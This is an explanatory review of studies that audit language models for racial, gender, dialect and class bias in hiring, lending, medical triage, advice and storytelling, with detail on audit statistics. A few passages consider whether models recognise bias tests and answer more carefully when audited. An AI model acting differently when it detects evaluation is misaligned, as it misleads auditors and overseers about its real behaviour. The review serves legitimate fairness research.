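Later hiring audits are just as mixed. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports gaps that changed with the platform, the type of résumé and the combination of race and sex. Some of its effects look very large, at more than two standard deviations, partly because the models gave nearly identical scores within each group, so even a moderate gap spans several standard deviations. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias in four models, including with Indian surnames that signal caste. Models shown a man and a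 woman side by side tend to choose the woman slightly more often, but *Fragile preferences* found that the order of the candidates mattered far more.

### Advice about a named person

Salinas and colleagues found the clearest disadvantage for Black people and women, in advice rather than in screening. They asked GPT-4 for numbers about a named person: what to offer for that person's bicycle, car or house, how likely they were to win a chess match or an election, how early a sports team would draft them, or what starting salary to offer them. They collected 168,000 answers by combining 42 versions of the questions with 40 names and repeating each combination 100 times.

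In most situations, GPT-4 gave less favourable numbers for Black names than for White ones, and for women's names than for men's. Black women's names received the least favourable numbers. Basketball was the only situation that consistently favoured Black names. Five other models, including GPT-4o, showed a similar pattern. In the purchase questions, the lower numbers would harm the seller, who never sees the conversation and has no reason to suspect that a buyer's low offer came from a chatbot.

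The name affected GPT-4's answers most when the prompt contained little other information. Adding a numerical anchor, such as the car's guide price, made purchase offers virtually identical across groups. Descriptions in words reduced disparities less reliably. Adding details of a house created a racial gap in the suggested offers, and some replies included the explicit assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood.

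This may explain part of the disagreement with the hiring audits, since a full job application contains much more information than a bare name, but it cannot explain why many models favoured Black or female applicants when the applications were otherwise identical.

### Tests in medicine and lending

Black and Hispanic patients in the United States receive less treatment for pain than White patients, and a model could learn this pattern from medical text. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, published in November 2026, Richard Young and Alice Matthews tested 17 models on up to 56 written cases. They varied the patient's sex and identified the patient as White, Black, Hispanic or Asian, either directly or through a name. They compared each patient with a White man who had the same symptoms. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after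 they corrected for the number of tests.

A study with too little data can miss a real difference, so Young and Matthews also calculated the largest difference their data could not rule out. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, any gap in estimated pain severity was at most about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and in 9 of 238 comparisons the data could not rule out a gap of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. Six differences were significant when the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons only within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients.

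Their trial runs show how easily an audit can go wrong. When a case stated the patient's own pain rating, the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers. Those answers could not reveal bias, so the researchers removed the ratings. In another test, Google's Gemma 3 seemed to rate every minority patient's pain above a White man's. Almost all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. An audit that used only that name for White men could have reported a bias against them.

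*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models discriminate when they act as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. It covers 7,909 decisions on hiring, lending and medical triage from four models. Some requests told the model to reason first, to imagine a debate between two reviewers, or to say whether more information was needed. Each decision came from a single request, and no model used a tool or worked through several steps. The results therefore concern the wording of the request, and bias could still build up over a longer task.

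An early draft of their work reported a substantial disparity that was a statistical mistake. The researchers had compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two runs of the same request. Six random numbers spread out more than two do. For normally distributed noise, the expected gap between the highest and lowest is 2.53 standard deviations for six numbers and 1.13 for two, a ratio of about 2.25. The draft had reported a ratio of about 2.4, nearly all of which chance alone would produce.

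After the correction, 4 of 34 tests showed a significant difference between groups, all in hiring and none in lending or triage. White men's names had the lowest average score in all four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The direction was less consistent in the other tests. In one that just missed significance, Black men's names scored lowest.

In one of the four hiring tests, Anthropic's Sonnet advanced 50% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. This is below the 0.8 threshold, but the test used only 24 profiles, each judged twice per group. Even if all 48 decisions per group were independent, z would be about 1.4, below the 1.96 needed for significance.

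### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Gao and colleagues suggest that early post-training left the pro-White patterns of internet text in place, that later versions overcorrected, and that the newest are approaching neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues also suspect that efforts to correct bias caused the tilt towards women and minorities. The pain audit loosely fits this idea, since the small differences in favour of Black patients were weaker when only a name signalled race. Training that made models more cautious when race was mentioned explicitly could explain this, but Young and Matthews did not test that explanation.

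Some of the evidence fits this explanation poorly. GPT-3.5-turbo also went through post-training, so the cause has to be a change in the post-training method, and companies publish little about such changes. Meta released both Llama models in 2024, yet the smaller one had the largest pro-Black gap in the table and the larger one had no significant gap. Gao and colleagues also point out that models which favour White names tend to favour men, as we would expect if both gaps had a single underlying cause. But the correlation between the two gaps in their table is about 0.3 with GPT-3.5-turbo and close to zero without it.

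Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by taking a model whose developer has released copies from each stage of training and giving every copy the same pairs of applications. A copy from before post-training may not reliably answer yes or no, but researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words. If the hypothesis is right, the early copy should favour White names and the gap should reverse at a later stage. To find the cause, researchers could repeat that stage without the examples that discourage discrimination. If the gap still reversed, those examples could not be the cause. Newer models may also detect an audit and answer more carefully, which would make them look fairer in tests than in use.

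Whatever the cause, a gap in either direction is unequal treatment. Title VII protects White and male applicants too, and an applicant whom a model rejects because of a name is no better off if another employer's model has the opposite bias. Gao and colleagues also consider both the original bias and its reversal unequal treatment. The legal category is less certain, however. Salinas and colleagues regard name audits as evidence towards disparate impact, because a name is only a proxy for race, but they note that some legal scholars disagree.

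### What a name swap leaves out

Matched applications remove the differences between real applicants. Gaebler and colleagues also looked at GPT-3.5's scores for the 801 original applications. Black and Hispanic applicants received the top score more often than White applicants, but White applicants more often scored at least 4 out of 5. Neither estimate was precise. These scores show that the tilt towards minorities found in the experiment need not carry over to every cut-off an employer might choose.

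Removing names and pronouns made little difference to these results. The applications still contained other proxies, which a name swap does not test. Morla and colleagues also found that a name's apparent social class closely tracked its apparent race, so their results may partly reflect class.

Most of these experiments also test a language model on its own, using the researchers' own prompt. An employer's system may extract data from the résumé, apply fixed requirements, rank applicants with a predictive model trained on past hires, and pass a shortlist to a recruiter. Each step can add or remove a disparity. Roy and colleagues argue that an audit should cover the whole configured system, including its screening rules and permissions. A name swap can do this only if the auditor can send test applications through the employer's actual system and see which ones are selected.

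## How far the result depends on the test

Audits of the same language model can reach opposite conclusions. In a 2024 study by Huy Nghiem and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B chose women's names more often when selecting among job candidates, but suggested lower salaries for women when given one candidate at a time. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) cites this result and argues that many such contradictions come from the format of the audit, not from the model.

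### Rating, ranking and dividing money

Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education, using about 1.3 million campaigns on the fundraising site GoFundMe as a guide, and varied the claimant's name and the cause of the hardship. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several appeals by priority, or divided $10,000 among several claimants.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White ones, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, the same models placed Asian claimants 0.067 positions below White ones, or about one place lost in every 15 lists. Hispanic claimants ranked 0.044 positions lower, a difference just short of statistical significance, and there was no effect for Black claimants. Only Asian claimants, therefore, clearly went from an advantage to a penalty.

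When the appeals were identical apart from the names, the typical model gave every claimant the same amount every time. Lukk then disguised the comparison by giving each claimant a different story and rotating the names so that no group had better stories overall. Equal splits fell to 2% of the race comparisons, and the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of which group it favored. Random differences raise that average, but there are none when a model always splits the money equally. The cause of the hardship mattered more than the name, as claimants with an outside cause, such as a layoff, received $469 more on average than those whose own choice had caused the problem.

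Format cannot explain all the disagreement between audits. Lukk likens the ranking penalty to the bias against minorities or women found in four earlier audits. By Lukk's tally, all four showed the models one person at a time, but Gaebler and colleagues also used that design and found the opposite. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested two formats on anonymised résumés with cultural cues. Indian and Malay candidates ranked low in both, though Indian candidates did worst in direct comparisons and Malay women did worst when models scored and shortlisted candidates.

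### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in decisions that regulators watch. They sent 40,726 requests to five models: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. For each of hiring, lending and medical triage, they took 12 invented profiles from Morla and colleagues and paired each profile with the 40 names Lukk used. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four profiles, with ties allowed. In the disguised rankings, the four profiles differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position in the list.

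The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men. With 36 tests at the 5% level, about two would look significant by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method sorts the m results by p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance alone were at work. It finds the last result in the order that satisfies

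p(k) ≤ (k / m) × 0.05

and accepts that result and all those before it. None of the 36 comparisons passed.

A few results came close to significance. Loan applicants with Black names scored 0.045 points higher than those with White names, with a p-value of roughly 0.003, which would count as significant in a study with only one test. In hiring the advantage was 0.047 points, about half of what Lukk found. A small rating advantage may therefore be real, but it had little practical effect, since the share of yes answers in hiring differed by only 0.2 percentage points. The rating advantage also shrank from 0.075 points to 0.009 when the researchers let two of the models reason before answering.

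### What a null result can rule out

A small study can miss a real gap, so a null result means little without a detection floor, the smallest true gap that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting. The floor depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study:

detection floor = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

In the first hiring rankings, the standard error was 0.090 positions, so the smallest difference the test could reliably detect was about 0.25. Lukk's ranking penalty was 0.067, and the test could easily have missed a penalty of that size.

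An equivalence test can go further and exclude a gap of a given size. The researchers choose a margin, here the size of the gap that Lukk published, and calculate a 90% interval:

estimate ± 1.645 × standard error

If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the margin, the data rule out a gap as large as the margin. For hiring ratings, the upper end was just under 0.085 points and the margin was 0.090, so Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an advantage as large as Lukk's, though they could not conclude that the advantage was zero.

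For rankings, they added 600 disguised hiring lists per model to the original 150. The new estimate was 0.008 positions, with an interval from about −0.036 to 0.052, inside the margin of 0.067. They did not enlarge the samples for lending and triage.

| Ranking test | Detection floor (positions) | Excludes a gap of 0.067? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiring, first sample | 0.251 | No |
| Hiring, enlarged sample | 0.074 | Yes |
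| Lending | 0.132 | No |
| Triage | 0.232 | No |

The hiring result has two weaknesses. Vohra and Ravikiran disclose that they decided to enlarge the sample after seeing the first estimate. They also compared Black and White applicants, whereas Lukk's 0.067 was a penalty for Asian claimants, so there could still be a small ranking penalty for Asian job applicants.

A null result also means little if the analysis would miss a real gap. To check this, the researchers added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For the smaller sizes in dispute, 0.10 and 0.05, their estimates were fairly close, at 0.08 and 0.03, but they could not distinguish either from zero.

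Finally, they gave Lukk's appeals to their five models. The ratings again favoured Black claimants and the rankings again disadvantaged Asian ones, though neither effect was statistically significant. This hints that something about the charity appeals produces the reversal. Lukk's ban on ties may also have contributed, because a model that can't tie identical appeals has to order them arbitrarily.

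### Whether models recognise the test

Lukk suggests that models split money equally because they recognise a bias test and give the socially acceptable answer. Lukk notes that they rarely split it equally when the appeals differed in the cause of the hardship. But the cause of a hardship is a plausible reason to give someone more or less aid. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, with candidates who were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models declared a tie in all of these lists, as they did in all the lists where only the racial signal of the name changed. A tie may simply be the right answer when applications are otherwise identical.

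In a separate session, the researchers showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. Answering in their own words, the models called 89% of the undisguised race lists fairness or bias tests, as well as 89% of the hobby lists, 2% of the disguised lists and none of the single applications. When the question was multiple choice and included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", they chose that answer for 70% of the disguised lists and 74% of the placebo lists. The placebo lists contained no comparison between groups, so the option itself seems to have prompted the answer.

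Most of the name-based hiring audits showed models one application at a time. If those models behaved like these five, recognition is unlikely to explain the results. The evidence is indirect, however, because a model's later description of a request does not show what influenced its original decision.

### The order of the list

In the disguised rankings, the candidate listed first gained 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine lists. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect. The difference was too uncertain to show that being listed first mattered more, but it mattered at least about as much.

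Longer lists can make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that models' answers moved towards the start of the list as the number of options grew, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. In *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026), a small model did well at finding the résumé that matched a job when that résumé came first, but significantly worse when it came last of 15.

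If an employer shuffles the applications, this error affects all groups equally. But an alphabetical list, or one sorted by an earlier screening tool, could regularly put one group near the top. The final gap would then look like a response to race even if the model had ignored the names.

### The wording of the job advertisement

Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied both the job advertisement and the candidate. They asked six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. The request stated the candidate's sex or race outright.

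Women's scores averaged 6.72 for advertisements with words such as "competitive" and 7.53 for those with words such as "supportive". Men's averages differed less, at 6.85 and 7.11. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe this as a penalty for women, but most of the change was the loss of an advantage, since women scored 0.42 points above men under the supportive wording and only 0.13 below them under the competitive wording.

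The results for race followed a similar pattern. One set of advertisements promised equal opportunity, and the other asked for things like "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style".

| Stated race | Equal-opportunity wording | Cultural-fit wording | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |
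| Asian | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |

Black candidates lost the most, but White candidates had the lowest average under both wordings. An auditor who used only the first set would report a bias of more than a point against White candidates, but would find Black and White candidates almost level using only the second. The averages also hide differences between models. Under the cultural-fit wording, Mistral scored non-White candidates 1.27 points below White ones.

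Kitahara and Yamaguchi also told the models to play job seekers and rate their own interest. The cultural-fit wording lowered interest by 1.60 points for Black personas and 0.68 for White ones. With no race stated, the drop was 0.73, which suggests that the label caused the extra loss for Black personas. They ran this no-race comparison only for job seekers, not for recruiters. The recruiter requests also included almost no information about the candidate except the label. The researchers acknowledge that full résumés would probably produce smaller effects.

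Other experiments confirm that the way a test signals race can change the result. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law (*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, 2026). On average, the advice differed little or not at all between Black and White users when first names signaled race, but it often differed when the user's race was stated. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, the direction of the gap also depended on the cue. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that most models showed less bias when names replaced explicit labels. A model that passes a test using names may therefore still treat people differently when something else indicates their race.

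### Why a name signals class as well as race

In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues asked 11,530 people in the United States about 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents assumed people with White and Asian names had the most education and income, followed by people with Black names and then Hispanic ones. They placed Black names in a lower class than White names even when told both people had the same level of education. The gap was much smaller, but still present, for Ivy League graduates.

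Language models vary in how strongly they associate names with social status. Morla and colleagues asked four models about the status of the names in their audit. One model judged 93% of the Black names to be lower status, and another judged none of them to be. Ten human volunteers judged the Black names to be lower status in 56% of their ratings. No model or volunteer judged any White name to be lower status. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cautions that a model that associates a surname with an elite university will not necessarily favour that surname in a decision.

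It is difficult to choose names that signal race without also signaling class. Gaddis (2017) found that people were more likely to perceive DaShawn and Tanisha as Black than Jalen and Nia, which are more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. An auditor who picks the names that signal race most clearly will therefore tend to pick names that also suggest a lower class.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw. If employers reject Black applicants partly because they assume Black applicants are poor, that assumption is part of how racial discrimination works, and removing it from the test would understate the harm. If the aim is to isolate race, class distorts the result. Butler and Homola defend the method in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, and Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that class signals do not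 influence how people respond. Lukk chose names with similar ratings for competence and hard work, and Vohra and Ravikiran reused them. This brings both tests closer to measuring race alone, but people with other names may face larger gaps.

### What a sound audit needs

Even a careful audit can create a false gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their rating instructions, Black applicants seemed to score about 0.3 points below White ones. But the schedule for this part of the study had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications. Under the original wording, those applications averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the ones with White names. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the effect fell to 0.01 points.

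A sound audit would have these features:

- Several formats, including the one the institution will use. A model's ratings of single applicants do not show how it will rank a shortlist.
- Realistic material. A lending professional gave the loan profiles that Vohra and Ravikiran used only 2.92 out of 5 for containing enough information to decide. Realism can also change the result: in earlier work that Keita and colleagues cite, simple anti-bias instructions failed once the researchers added realistic context.
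- More than one signal of group membership, with names pretested for the class they suggest.
- Planted disparities as small as the gaps in dispute, and placebo comparisons to show how large a gap chance produces.
- A main comparison chosen in advance, a correction for the number of tests, and a stated detection floor.
- A check that every group had the same applications, in the same places in the list.
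- A date, a record of the model version, and a repeat when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, audited four models in September 2025 and returned a year later. Only one was still available in the same way under the same name, and its pattern of bias had changed significantly.

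## Tests of stereotypes, dialect and accent

The audits described so far reveal a person's group to the model, either directly or through a cue such as a name. Post-training may have taught a model to respond carefully to those signals but not to less obvious ones. Psychologists use indirect tests for a similar reason, since people may hide a prejudice in a questionnaire or not know they have it. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) sort the indirect tests that researchers have adapted from psychology into three types: word association, text generation and decisions.

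The best-known test for people is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which a person sorts faces and words using two keys. In one round, White faces share a key with pleasant words and Black faces share a key with unpleasant ones. The next round reverses the pairings. Many people are slower in the second round, and psychologists take the delay as evidence of an association in memory. A language model's response time depends mostly on its hardware and design, so researchers have to measure something else.

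### Word association and the decisions that follow

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, began with GPT-4, which seemed unbiased on the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). When given questions that could not be answered from the information provided, such as which of two unemployed people did not work hard enough, GPT-4 correctly answered that it could not tell in 98% of cases. The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models a list of words and two labels, such as "Julia" and "Ben", and told them to write one label after each word.

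Let a and b be the labels, A the words that a stereotype links to a, and B the words that it links to b. N(a, A) is the number of A words that the model paired with a. The score, as set out in an earlier version of the study, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), is:

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

Each fraction is the share of a label's words that fit the stereotype. A score of 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype, 0 means there is no pattern, and −1 means every pairing goes against it. In one answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave "girl" five arts and two sciences, and "boy" five sciences and two arts. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another answer, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which scores 1.

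The researchers tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found bias on 19 of them across the eight models. Associations were strongest for race, although names of Asian and Hispanic origin produced none. The larger models tended to have higher scores, and no model refused the task.

In the second test, the models had to make a decision related to the association. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. It also tended to choose Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia to lead one on weddings. Across the eight models, the decisions were biased on 19 of 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word lists were. The models refused about 20% of the requests.

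This is the opposite of what most name-swap audits found in hiring. One reason may be that the model wrote the profiles itself. If it gave the White candidate more management experience, the stereotype would have entered when it wrote the profile, and the recommendation could follow from that. The request also did not allow a tie. When Bai and colleagues showed GPT-4 one profile at a time and asked for a yes or no, its answers were less biased. It nearly always agreed that a female student should study science, although it agreed even more readily that she should study humanities.

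### Extra reasoning behind the same answer

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Researchers can use the length of that reasoning, counted in tokens (short pieces of text), as a rough equivalent of a person's response time. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, used it to build a version of the IAT for five reasoning models.

Each request asked the model to sort a single name, such as Steve, using one of two rules. One rule put men's names under "career" and women's under "family", and the other did the reverse. Because the rule determined the answer, a correct answer was not evidence about bias, so the researchers compared only how much reasoning the model used under each rule.

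OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the rule went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of ten tests, with effects of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern in eight tests, with smaller effects. In the tests on race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more reasoning tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. It mentioned the Implicit Association Test (IAT) by name 1,672 times in its reasoning.

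Nearly all the refusals came in the race tests, and they also differed by model. About 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against the stereotype, for example by grouping Black names with pleasant words, while about 84% of Claude's came when the rule matched it. Claude's reversal did not extend to age, where, like the other four models, it used more reasoning to group old people with pleasant words and young people with unpleasant ones. Anthropic's safety training may have covered race and gender more thoroughly than age.

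All five models also used more reasoning to group insects with pleasant words and flowers with unpleasant ones. Longer reasoning therefore seems to be a general response to a rule that contradicts common usage, and need not involve prejudice. Lee and Lai examined what the models wrote, where it was available, and found that the content did not readily explain the differences in length. Their results do not establish that the models reasoned in stereotypes or would have decided anything differently.

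### The same meaning in another dialect

Dialect tests come closer to ordinary use, because people write to chatbots in their own English. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted the "matched guise" technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. The researchers took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy", and its translation "I am so happy". They put each text into an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, and compared how likely the model was to continue with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". They repeated the test with unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different things.

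The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4 from 2023. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than the stereotypes about African Americans in any of the comparison surveys, which went back to 1933. Yet when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, most of the models gave adjectives more positive than those in any of those surveys.

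The researchers then asked the models to judge the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook or guard, and speakers of standard English with jobs such as professor or economist. In invented criminal trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was described as guilty of first-degree murder, they chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

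Further checks make it less likely that the models were simply reacting to unfamiliar text. Their responses to Appalachian English and to text with random errors could not account for the results, and larger models had stronger negative associations with African American English even though they processed it better.

Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of the model's answers. The table gives the average favourability of each model's strongest adjectives, on a scale from −2 to 2.

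| What the request revealed | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race, stated outright | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first change is statistically significant and the second is not. The two models probably differ in other ways too, so the comparison is imperfect, but a more recent study supports the idea that post-training acts mainly on obvious signals. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) compared copies of the same models before and after post-training. Before post-training, the models responded only slightly to a candidate's demographic identity. Afterwards, they responded far more, favouring women and Black candidates and penalising disabled ones. This study is close to the experiment needed to explain the reversal in the name-swap audits, and it suggests that post-training created most of the tilt instead of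 overcorrecting a large bias in the other direction.

Post-training may work against dialect speakers. Developers often use a reward model, which scores answers to train the language model to produce ones that score well. *Rejected Dialects* found that reward models matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on texts in African American English than on those in mainstream English. The reward models also often gave the African American English texts lower scores, and steered conversations towards mainstream English even when the user had written in African American English. Training on such scores could teach a language model to favour mainstream English.

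Comparing African American English with standard English cannot show whether a model is responding to race or to the dialect's low prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada tried to separate the two by adding Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, which come from the same country but differ in prestige, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). The researchers wrote 260 groups of sentences with the same meaning in all four varieties. They asked ten open-weight models to judge the writer as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, to test whether bias grows as the relationship gets closer. From more than half a million scores for words such as "reliable" and "shady", they found that the models associated different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that only the dialect can explain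 a difference between sentences that mean the same thing. That is right, but a model may also understand Nigerian Pidgin less well, which would need a different remedy from prejudice.

Accent raises the same problem in speech. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which landlords in mostly White areas were less likely to offer appointments to callers who sounded Black or Chicano. An AI model that scores recorded answers could give a speaker with an unfamiliar accent a low score because it recognizes the words incorrectly or because it penalizes the accent itself. Giving the model a correct transcript along with the recording would help separate these causes, since any remaining penalty could not come from recognition errors alone.

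### Stereotypes across thousands of stories

If a model makes most of its secretaries women, only a large sample of its stories can reveal the pattern. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 short stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each request specified one trait of the main character, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. Combining the 79 traits with the 36 situations gave 2,844 stories per model in each language. Other language models then recorded which further traits each story had given the character.

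The researchers looked for traits that appeared together unusually often. For a trait a that the request specified and a trait b that the model added, they calculated:

lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

If 10% of the characters in a set of stories had administrative jobs, but 25% of the women did, the lift would be 2.5. The researchers found 1,580 statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. Most were harmless, such as older characters being retired. To identify the harmful ones, they asked 247 people in Britain whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted a pair as harmful if the median answer was at least 4 out of 5. About 15% of the pairs met this standard.

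Every model produced some stereotyped associations, from about 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash. Twelve of the 23 models linked Jewish characters with finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters with the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. By comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus scores 99.7% on the BBQ benchmark, where GPT-4 also had a near-perfect score.

The models' stereotypes varied with the language of the request. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. A link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost exclusively in languages the models associated with developing countries. Other associations, such as poverty with disability and women with administrative work, appeared in all ten languages. An audit in English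 alone would miss many of the associations speakers of other languages encounter.

The researchers also had the 23 models rate the same pairs for harm. The models' ratings broadly agreed with human ratings (a correlation of 0.62), but the models underrated harm in stereotypes about age, income, education, religion and immigration status, and slightly overrated it for gender. Education and income were also among the traits with the most harmful associations, so a developer who relies on a model to check its own stories is likely to miss problems where they are most common.

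About 90% of the British raters were White, and they may have missed stereotypes that are hurtful elsewhere, so the true count could be higher. A story can also reinforce a harmful stereotype without misstating the facts, for example by reflecting that more women than men work in administrative jobs. The harm is representational, as no one in the study was refused anything.

### Whether an association changes a decision

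The main objection to these tests is that a model could link "Julia" with "wedding" and still judge a real Julia fairly. A model that knows which stereotypes exist will tend to reproduce them when it has to sort words into two groups. Bai and colleagues partly accept this objection and do not necessarily want a model to score zero, because such a model might be unable to recognise a stereotype. They recommend using the score as a first sign of where to look.

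The researchers found a link between the two tests. They had GPT-4 sort the words and then make the related decision, and fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with a score. The coefficient was 0.986, so each one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by e^0.986, or about 2.68. If the chance of such a decision was 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1.

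But GPT-4 did both tasks in response to a single request. It had already written "Julia" next to "wedding" when it chose who should lead the wedding workshop, so it may have been staying consistent with its own text. The link is therefore weak evidence about decisions made without first writing a word list.

*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to medicine with ten models. The average association score was 0.61 for race and 0.56 for social and economic status. A score of about 0.6 means that the model sorted roughly four words in five according to the stereotype. Higher scores again predicted biased decisions, but some of these decisions were themselves close to word associations. In one, the model invented a Black patient and a White patient and then said which was more likely to be described as "adherent" and which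 as "resistant", a question a doctor would not ask before choosing a treatment. Young and Matthews, who asked models about pain and treatment directly, found no significant difference by race or sex.

Scores can also change greatly with the model's settings. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that letting models reason before answering reduced measured bias by up to 91%, though the effect varied widely between models and topics. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction. A word-association score from one configuration is therefore a poor guide to how another will behave, and an even poorer one to whom it will recommend for a job.

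The objection is weaker against the dialect studies. Hofmann and colleagues measured convictions and job matches directly, although they gave the models no information about the speakers beyond their dialect. A real case file or application would contain far more, which might shrink the effect, just as adding details such as a car's guide price shrank the effect of names. A correspondence audit could test this by sending complete applications that list the same qualifications but have cover letters in two different dialects.

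Other researchers have measured the quality of the answers that dialect speakers receive. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions in non-standard varieties of English, and accuracy fell by up to 20%. Three grammatical features explained most of the loss: "y'all", leaving out "is" or "are", and using "it" where standard English has "there". *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) tested a product already in use, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Rufus gave lower-quality answers to questions in minority dialects, and typing errors widened the gap. These two studies are the strongest evidence that dialect affects the answers a person gets from a language model, though they measured worse service, not refused jobs or loans.

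### New biases between invented groups

A model can also discriminate without having learned any stereotype from text. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago, used an experiment that psychologists had designed for people. The player assigns candidates to jobs and learns after each choice whether the candidate succeeded. The candidates belong to four invented groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, and all are equally likely to succeed in any job.

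Human players gradually associated groups with particular jobs. If a Tufa candidate failed as a doctor, players became less likely to choose another Tufa for that post. The models sorted the groups into separate jobs even more sharply. InternetUA's *На основі власного досвіду. ШІ може самостійно формувати нові упередження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, says that the researchers tested 15 models and that OpenAI's o3 divided the groups most. Newer and more capable models tended to do worse.

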